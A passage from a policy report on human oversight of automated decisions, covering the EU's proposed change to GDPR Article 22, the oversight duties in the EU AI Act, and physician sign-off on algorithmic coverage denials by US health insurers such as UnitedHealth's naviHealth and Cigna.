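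Supporters' main argument is legal certainty. A lender that builds an automated service wants to know beforehand whether it is lawful, and the word "necessary" doesn't settle the question. The problem is real, because regulators did not apply the strictest reading in their own 2018 guidelines. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to produce a shortlist, because reading them all was not practically possible. But they did not make clear whether a lender that received fifty applications a day, and could employ someone to read them, had to do so.

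Industry makes the wider argument about cost. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, a group of associations that includes technology and medical device companies complained that digital rules overlap and often contradict each other, creating unnecessary costs and bureaucracy and holding back innovation. They were defending the whole package, of which Article 22 is a small part. Automation can also help customers directly, since someone who gets a loan decision in thirty seconds doesn't spend a week wondering whether to give up the flat.

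EDRi replies that necessity has always meant more than convenience in EU law. An organisation has to show that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. EDRi argues that if organisations may ignore the option of using a human, a company can make automation "necessary" by designing its service around it, and the test no longer separates what the contract requires from what is "organisationally convenient". People would then have to object afterwards to decisions that the company should have justified beforehand. EDRi expects automation to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

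This objection is strong on the meaning of "necessary", because the test no longer restricts anything if a company can meet it by pointing to its own choice of software. The prediction about human intervention is less certain, because the proposal replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and kept the third, which contains the right to human intervention and the other minimum safeguards. For loans, insurance and phone contracts, the EU rules would have been close to the British ones. Decisions by public authorities, such as those on benefits, would have changed much less, because they rarely depend on a contract.

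Ride-hailing drivers have contracts, so Uber could have argued that suspending them automatically was necessary to perform those contracts, even though the team in Kraków could have reviewed the cases first. The Platform Work Directive would have blocked that argument, but only in the few countries that have implemented it so far.

The proposal also did not clarify how much a human has to do before a decision stops being solely automated, the question that kept Uber in court for years. It would have made it clearer to companies when software may decide alone, but the Commission kept the word "solely" without defining it.

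### Struck out in February, back in April

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has to agree on the proposal with the European Parliament. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency drafts compromises for the others to discuss. Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026.

The Cypriot draft of 20 February 2026 omitted the Commission's amendment to Article 22. *Datenschutz-Reform*, a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org, published the draft and noted that fully automated decisions would remain prohibited. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal of both the amendment and a narrower definition of personal data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from 17 March, credited academics, regulators and campaigners with changing the governments' minds, but still called for the rejection of the entire package.

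A milder version of the amendment appeared within two months. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), dated 17 April, several governments had asked for a new text on Article 22. The presidency told them that its version kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the character of the article as a right. But an accompanying recital repeated the Commission's main point that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only means of making it. The presidency presented this as a clarification that would make the contract exception easier to apply.

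The Council of the EU circulated the next draft on 21 May. The recital now begins by describing a person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. A few lines later, it adds that the fact that a human could make the decision does not prevent an organisation from using software alone. The draft therefore restores the right that campaigners had objected to losing, but also gives companies the reading of "necessary" that they wanted.

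A recital does not bind courts in the way an article does, but judges use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear. The Court of Justice recognised the right to an explanation in 2025, even though only the GDPR's preamble had stated it explicitly. A bank defending its automated refusals would quote the new recital. The Court could still hold that the recital contradicts the article, particularly because EU law on fundamental rights has its own strict standard of necessity.

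By late June the presidency had produced five compromise texts and a draft mandate for talks with Parliament. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it said the draft, which would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR, would bring businesses swift relief while preserving protections for individuals. *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech technology association AAVIT, reports that the Council took the item off its agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The industry groups welcomed the delay because they thought the Council had weakened the package too much.

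### The October position and Parliament

Ireland took over the presidency on 1 July and reopened parts of the text, including a clause on using personal data to develop and run AI. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* describes how the Cypriot presidency had moved that clause from the articles to a recital in May, and how the Irish presidency moved it back in September. The spring drafts are therefore a poor guide to what the governments finally accepted.

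The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Helen McEntee, the Irish minister for foreign affairs and trade, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The position keeps the current definition of personal data. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists other changes to the GDPR on scientific research, excessive requests, sensitive data in AI systems and deadlines for reporting data breaches.

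That list does not mention automated decisions. This is weak evidence that the Council left Article 22 alone, because a clarification of the contract exception is the sort of change a short summary would omit. Comparing Article 22 and recital 38 in the negotiating mandate, Council document 14756/26, with the GDPR would settle the question. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* links to the document. If the recital still says that a human alternative doesn't matter, lenders will have gained most of what the Commission offered them in 2025, whether or not the Council changed Article 22.

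Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed on one, and the two can start talks only once Parliament has done so. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* cites an assessment of the party groups by noyb, the privacy organisation that Max Schrems founded. In noyb's view, most members of the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have so far defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the package. In March, the heads of government had asked for agreement on all the pending omnibus proposals before the end of 2026.

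## The EU AI Act's duty to design for human oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR protects a person only if no human had real influence on the decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no such condition. It lists uses of AI that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as sorting CVs, scoring borrowers and assessing claims for public benefits, and requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, argues that earlier legislation was not enough because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a result, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a job applicant was treated unfairly.

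The approach comes from product safety law. Just as a factory saw needs an emergency stop whether or not the worker asks for one, a high-risk AI system must come with the means to oversee it. This protects applicants who have never heard of the law, but it gives them few rights to invoke. The organisation must tell an applicant that it is using the system. She can also complain to the authority that enforces the Act, and she can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. But the Act doesn't entitle her to have a human look at her case again, so she still needs Article 22 for that.

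### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 contains the main rule, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The company that supplies the system must enable the overseers to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
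- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A recruiter can disregard a hiring tool's ranking by reading the applications in a different order, and can override it by adding a low-ranked applicant to the shortlist. Reversing a rejection after it has been sent is harder, because the applicant may have taken another job. In a safe state, unread applications would probably wait for a recruiter and no rejection letters would go out.

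The Commission worried in 1992 that officials would defer to software. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls this tendency automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Nobody has to show that the overseers resist it, so a supplier might argue that a warning on the login screen is enough.

The five abilities in Article 14 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Article also doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A tool that rejects applicants by itself could comply if someone competent monitors it and can step in, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the rejections.

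### Who builds the oversight and who staffs it

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, a company that makes hiring software can build in an override button, but it relies on the employer to assign an attentive recruiter.

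The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

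If the provider's instructions require recruiters to read every rejected application, an employer that doesn't do so may be breaking the law. But companies market hiring software as a way to save time, so they have little reason to write such an instruction. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the oversight measures.

Breaches by either side can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document their human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who holds the job, but not whether they have been trained or have ever overridden the system.

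McClune (2026) overstates the problem in *AI's human in the loop means you* when she complains that nobody explains who this person is or how anyone will enforce the rule, since the Act provides for fines. Her other complaint, that the person who overrides the system gets penalised for it, is harder to answer, because Article 26 entitles overseers only to "necessary support" and, unlike the Platform Work Directive, does not ban punishing them.

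### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks a traveller's face against her own passport.

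Verifying a match separately lets the second reviewer catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer trusts the first, the figure stays at one in ten, despite the cost of a second salary. Uber said that it also had a two-person rule, but it did not show the appeal court how the two reviewers had worked. For biometric systems, the Act requires the logs to identify the people who verified each result. The preamble says that recording the separate checks automatically in the logs could be enough, and that one of the two people may be the system's operator.

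The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. The exception needs a basis in law, but the Act does not define when a second check is disproportionate. Police looking for an armed suspect can fairly argue that they can't wait for one, but that argument is much weaker for a detective comparing a still image with old photographs a week after a burglary.

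Police who use such systems on recorded material also need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based *solely* on the system's output. Where a national law removes the second reviewer, a suspect's protection therefore depends partly on the meaning of "solely", which has been much disputed under Article 22 of the GDPR.

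### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

Most of Article 14 was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, including the clause on automation bias. The proposal required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, while the final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The weaker requirement is reasonable because even the engineers who build large machine learning models do not fully understand them. The final text also added the requirements that oversight be proportionate and that stopping a system leave it in a safe state.

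The biometric rule became stricter and narrower. The 2021 version required confirmation by two people, but they did not have to work separately or be competent. It also had no exception for police or border guards. The member states' governments added that exception in their negotiating position of December 2022.

The most important new duty falls on deployers. The 2021 proposal included the requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority only in its non-binding preamble. The 2024 text moved it into Article 26 and added "support". The proposal also gave individuals no right to complain or to receive an explanation. Legislators added both rights during the negotiations, evidently because they thought duties on companies were not enough.

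### A CV-screening tool

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for ten jobs and uses software that scores each CV and recommends 100 people for interview. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Act names analysing and filtering job applications as high-risk uses. The employer can't avoid this classification by having a recruiter sign off the shortlist. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool will generally be high-risk if it materially influences who gets ahead, even when a human makes the final decision. The Act exempts some minor tools, such as software that only converts CVs into a standard format, but never a system that profiles people.

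A recruiter might instead paste the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the chatbot counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude uses like this. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the product ranking candidates. If the provider has consistently excluded hiring, an employer that uses the chatbot for it may become the provider, because it has changed the system's purpose. The employer would then be responsible for designing the oversight, which few personnel departments could do.

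For a purpose-built tool, good compliance might look like this:

| Ability under Article 14 | What the provider could supply | What the employer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | Error rates, and the kinds of CV it reads badly, such as those with career breaks | Train recruiters on these weaknesses |
| Stay aware of automation bias | An option to hide the score at first, and test cases with false scores | Run the tests and act on the results |
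| Interpret the output | The main reasons for each score and what would have changed it | Check that recruiters know what the score measures |
| Disregard, override or reverse | A button that moves an applicant to the shortlist, with room for a reason | Give recruiters the authority and time to use it |
| Stop the system | A switch that holds all applications and letters | Decide who may use it and who reads the applications meanwhile |

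The idea for the test cases comes from a non-binding guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), which recommends a "forced error" mode. The provider could insert an invented applicant with excellent qualifications and a very low score, and the employer could check whether the recruiter notices. The employer would learn much more from this than from a training certificate, and no real applicant would lose a job because of the test.

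The Act does not specify how much work human oversight must involve. Reading the 1,900 applications that the tool did not recommend would take 95 hours at three minutes each, or about two and a half working weeks. At ten seconds each, it would take just over five hours. Article 26 does not mention time, so an employer could claim that either arrangement complies as long as the recruiter is trained and may overrule the tool. A regulator could answer that ten seconds is too short for effective oversight, or that "necessary support" includes enough time. No court has had to decide this question because the rules do not apply yet.

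The Act also sets no expected override rate and does not expressly require employers to calculate one. Checking a sample of applications would be more useful. A recruiter could read 100 of the 1,900 applications without seeing their scores. If five deserved an interview, the tool probably passed over about 95 good candidates, although with such a small sample the real number could be from about 30 to 210. Without a check like this, the employer faces the same problem GAMIN's doctors had with the children for whom the computer printed nothing. Article 14 requires the provider to make such monitoring possible, but the instructions and the employer's own conscience largely determine how closely it looks at rejected candidates.

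The provider of a CV-screening tool judges for itself whether the tool satisfies Article 14, and no outside body has to approve the tool before it goes on sale. Among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems can require an independent assessment.

### Standards that are still drafts

Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of this detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

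When AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, a single draft standard covered human oversight, logging and transparency. A separate project for human oversight began in May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, published the resulting draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, five days after the high-risk rules had originally been due to apply. The public could comment until 7 October.

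The draft's table of contents lists topics that Article 14 leaves vague, including how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when a person cannot intervene in time, and overload. It sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, and it treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. It also includes testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. Automation bias gets no more than a page, while biometric identification, including the reviewers' independence from each other, gets about two. The standard is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may not specify how many recruiters an employer should assign.

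To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that they could skip the usual final vote on an AI standard if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. The standards bodies also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. If the committee skips the vote on the oversight standard, a trade union that finds the test for automation bias too weak may have to accept it until the next version.

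The Commission has also yet to issue guidance on how to meet the requirements. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 explain only which systems are high-risk, though it has promised others on compliance. A 2026 amendment to the Act added Article 26 to the subjects that the promised guidance must cover. That guidance would be a natural place to address reviewer time per case.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

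The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament approved the compromise text on 16 June 2026, according to a note from the Council of the European Union (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The wording of Article 14 did not change.

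The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that the standards were late, that the national authorities that would enforce the rules were also late, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs for companies and put the rules' effective application at risk. This reasoning has some merit, because a provider that designed its oversight tools in early 2026 might have had to rebuild them once the standard appeared, and in some countries it would have had no regulator to ask.

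The argument is much stronger for providers than for deployers. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to choose a competent recruiter, train her and let her overrule the software. The legislators could have kept the old date for that duty and delayed the rest, although the recruiter would have been limited to the controls in existing software. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities were concerned about postponing central protections while AI was developing so quickly, and suggested keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency.

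Another worry is that one delay will lead to another. The Commission originally wanted the rules to start once standards and other support were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, but the first date was also fixed and was still postponed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sensibly advises companies not to count on a further extension.

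The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the rules apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt the whole type and model. A company that sells a single copy of its CV-screening tool in November 2027 could still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting Article 14's design requirements, and employers who use it would not have to follow Article 26 either. Hiring software changes often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption before long, depending on what regulators consider a significant change. But a provider might also delay adding a better override function for fear of losing the exemption. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, but it has no end date for systems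 meant for private employers and banks.

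## Physician sign-off on algorithmic denials in American health insurance

The EU AI Act will eventually require employers and banks to assign competent, trained people with real authority to oversee high-risk systems. American health insurers have employed such people for decades because the law reserves some decisions for them. More than 31 million people get Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, through private insurers in an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. These insurers may not refuse care as medically unnecessary until a physician or another suitable health professional has reviewed the case.

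### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin who lived alone and was allergic to pain medicine, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. Her Medicare Advantage insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage such stays. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days.

naviHealth's assessments of whether Walter still qualified for coverage repeatedly mentioned the estimate, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in a 2023 series reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Two days before the denial, one of the company's medical directors cited the 16.6 days again and asserted that she had recovered too well to meet Medicare's criteria. Security Health Plan stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes from that June, her pain was at the top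 of the scale and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, to continue her recovery. She died in late 2022.

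A physician took part in this denial, as the law required, but used a prediction based on other patients as evidence that this one had recovered. naviHealth told STAT that it uses the tool only as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage determinations. Walter's file seems inconsistent with that statement, although one file can't show how the company's doctors usually worked.

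### How nH Predict works

A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and whether the patient can read a newspaper. The software searches a database of six million earlier patients for similar people and produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

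The estimate has a legitimate use in planning a patient's discharge. UnitedHealth Group says in a court brief, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), that the estimate lets coordinators arrange home care or order safety devices before the patient leaves. Several former employees told STAT that they had also found the tool helpful and objected only to how managers applied it.

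The estimate is much weaker as a test of who still needs care. Even a perfectly accurate average is too short for many patients, and the sickest are the most likely to need more time. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out that earlier patients' stays also depended on whether they had family at home and could afford to remain. If some of them left because their money ran out, the software will predict too short a stay for the next person. naviHealth had published no study of how accurate its predictions are.

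Medicare also uses a different test. It covers a nursing home stay while the patient needs skilled care every day, up to 100 days. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told the Senate about a patient who the tool predicted would leave after 13.2 days, although the patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care. Anyone who checked the prescription against the rules could have seen that the predicted date was wrong, but the plan did not pay for all of the additional days.

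### Targets for care coordinators

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020, a year after Walter's stay. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, coordinators in 2022 had a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the tool projected. The company cut the target to less than 1 per cent for 2023.

The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the tool projected a combined 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a total of 101 days. One coordinator told STAT about having 27 patients at a time. If the tool projected 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and the 1 per cent target would allow about four and a half extra days. A single patient who needed an extra week would put the group over the target unless another patient left early. The 2023 total included patients who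 went back to hospital soon after arriving, and their short stays could help a coordinator meet the target. The 2022 document did not mention these stays, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable.

The target effectively capped the override rate. naviHealth's spokesperson did not deny that it existed, but said that it was one of several measures and that the company did not apply it to individual patients or judge employees on it alone. The evidence about its effects is thinner because most of it comes from a few former employees. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a class action against UnitedHealth repeats the 1 per cent figure and alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projections. No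 court has yet ruled on that allegation.

Coordinators can approve care, but only a medical director can deny it, so a case goes to the director if the coordinator doesn't approve a longer stay. The law protects patients by requiring a professional to be involved in any denial. The target affected the step before that, because it gave coordinators a reason not to approve longer stays. The medical director therefore received the file from someone whose job depended partly on the predicted date. UnitedHealth's brief also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates, though they remain responsible for the schedule. The computer in the GAMIN system influenced which children a French doctor considered, while nH Predict influenced both which patients a doctor considered and when.

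The directors did not always consider the coordinator's view. In 2021 employees in at least two states complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients whom the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company had not known of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read the whole file. The concern has persisted in Congress, where Blumenthal (2025), in *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC*, raised the possibility that reviewers had been pressured to follow machine-generated recommendations.

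### The case against UnitedHealth

In November 2023 the families of two dead UnitedHealthcare members sued the company in federal court in Minnesota. One of the members, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reports the complaint's allegation that the insurer decided he could safely go home two and a half weeks after his doctor ordered physical therapy, although a therapist's notes still recorded paralysed and weak muscles. He stayed in care until he died a year later, which cost him about $150,000.

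UnitedHealth answers that only physicians deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually without relying on nH Predict. According to its February 2026 brief, about 1,500 coordinators worked on continuing stays and another 460 on requests for admission, with about 122 medical directors to review the cases they referred. New directors get eight to twelve weeks of training. The brief doesn't specify how long a director spends on a case.

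Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. In its plan documents, UnitedHealthcare promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, so the case now depends on whether the company met its own human-in-the-loop requirement.

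The two sides then disputed how much evidence UnitedHealth had to produce about the steps before a physician signed a denial. UnitedHealth agreed to hand over the criteria it used to evaluate medical directors, and documents showing that their pay did not depend on how many requests they denied. It refused to hand over the coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators don't deny care, so their targets could not show what the physicians had relied on.

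The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026), in which the magistrate judge found documents about coordinators "directly relevant". She ordered the company to produce records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. The company must also disclose whether it designed nH Predict to supplant physicians' decisions, but it doesn't have to produce the source code. She cited a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. That figure can't be used to separate the software's effect from that of naviHealth's staff and methods, which arrived at the same time, but the coordinators' records might make this possible.

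If the families win, the court will have to decide how much the missing human review was worth. The families argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because it did not include the review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't second-guess prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed it to add that defence and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

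At that point the court had not yet decided whether the families may represent other members. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) in that case allows written arguments on the same question until 22 December 2026.

### What reversals on appeal can show

The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. By the complaint's own estimate, only about 0.2 per cent of members appeal. Those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the figure does not show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

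HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests to 19 insurers for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 per cent of them, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials that were appealed. Out of every 100 denials overall, about 17 were reversed on appeal and 82 were never appealed.

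The 97 per cent figure, often cited against the algorithm, may reflect worse on the physicians. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, and that its medical directors never relied on it to deny them. If so, naviHealth's reviewers made these denials a year later without the tool. Some reversals probably followed new documents from the hospital, but professional review was supposed to catch cases like these before the patient had to appeal.

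Winning an appeal during a stay may not help for long. Gloria Bent twice got naviHealth's decisions reversed for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery in 2022. A third denial came a few days after the second reversal, and she lost that appeal. The morning after he came home he did not recognise her, and he spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. A former coordinator said a supervisor had told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could restart its review. naviHealth said that repeated denials can have legitimate reasons, such as the installation of a ramp the patient needed before going home.

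### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's physicians often signed denials without opening the patient's file. The insurer's PXDX system checks whether the tests and procedures on a claim are ones Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. Consumer Action (2023) reports that the software flags claims that don't match, and a company doctor signs off on the denials in batches. The treatments involved typically cost a few hundred dollars, and former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay rather than appeal.

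Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna physician said. The denials took about 100 hours in total, or two and a half weeks of work for one doctor.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. This is a good reason to automate approvals, but it doesn't explain what the doctors contributed to the denials. A former official who helped design the system said that colleagues had thought it might be in a legal grey zone, and that Cigna's lawyers had cleared it.

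A doctor may have had little to add on many of these claims. If a clinic entered the wrong code, a message asking it to check would help more than a medical opinion. But a patient with unusual symptoms may have needed a test that isn't on the list, and only someone who opens the file can find that out. Patients are also suing Cigna, and on 30 October 2026 they asked a federal court in California to let them represent 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

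### From the signature to the working conditions

Long before nH Predict existed, a federal judge held in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that Medicare patients in nursing homes must be assessed on the facts of their own case, and that Medicare's contractors may not deny claims by blanket rules that no law supports. Since January 2024, a federal regulation has expressly applied this principle to software. Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions on the individual's circumstances and may not use an algorithm that ignores them. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that software can help predict a length of stay, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending care and a clinician must first reassess the patient.

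The regulation would prohibit a denial based only on the 16.6-day estimate for Walter. It does not address a coordinator's target, and an insurer can argue that a reassessment took place whenever a clinician has recorded one. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty that European courts have had with "solely".

California's governor signed the Physicians Make Decisions Act in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. State law already allowed only competent licensed clinicians to deny care on medical grounds. The Act confirms that software may not do so. It also requires that software tools take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, not rely solely on group data, and be open to state inspection. Several other states passed laws in 2025, some of which took effect in 2026.

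| Rule | What it requires or forbids | Effect on targets, time and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulation | A professional reviews each medical denial, based on the individual's circumstances | None directly |
| California | A competent clinician decides, and the tool may not rely solely on group data | Deadlines for the insurer, but no minimum time for the reviewer |
| Arizona | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgement | Makes batch denials hard to defend |
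| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis for a medical denial | None directly |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | None directly |

Arizona's law comes closest to regulating review time, because it requires individual review, which nobody can plausibly do in 1.2 seconds. Texas has the broadest ban on software, since a partly automated denial is unlawful even if a physician participates. An insurer could still argue that a tool that only predicts a discharge date plays no part in the denial. None of these laws expressly prohibits a target like naviHealth's.

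These state laws also cover fewer people than their wording suggests. Federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, so California's Act would not have helped Lokken. State insurance laws generally don't bind employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and most Americans with job-based insurance are in such plans.

An older federal regulation, which implements the Affordable Care Act of 2010, does cover pay. It bars most private health plans from basing decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a person is to support denials. A coordinator with a length-of-stay target would have a fair argument under this rule. But the rule does not apply to Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth set its targets, and it does not prevent a plan from paying a doctor a flat salary to click through fifty claims in ten seconds.

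The federal government has also brought the combination of software screening and clinician review into traditional Medicare, which had required very little advance approval. It began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and planned to run it for six years. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria. A provider whose request is refused can resubmit it with more evidence.

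There is a decent case for starting with these treatments, because Medicare has had serious trouble with unnecessary and fraudulent billing for some of them. But WISeR pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for measures of quality, so the clinician who must decide each refusal works for a company that earns more when Medicare pays for less. naviHealth began with a similar offer to insurers, to manage their patients' care and share in the savings.

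## Employment rules in Colorado and California

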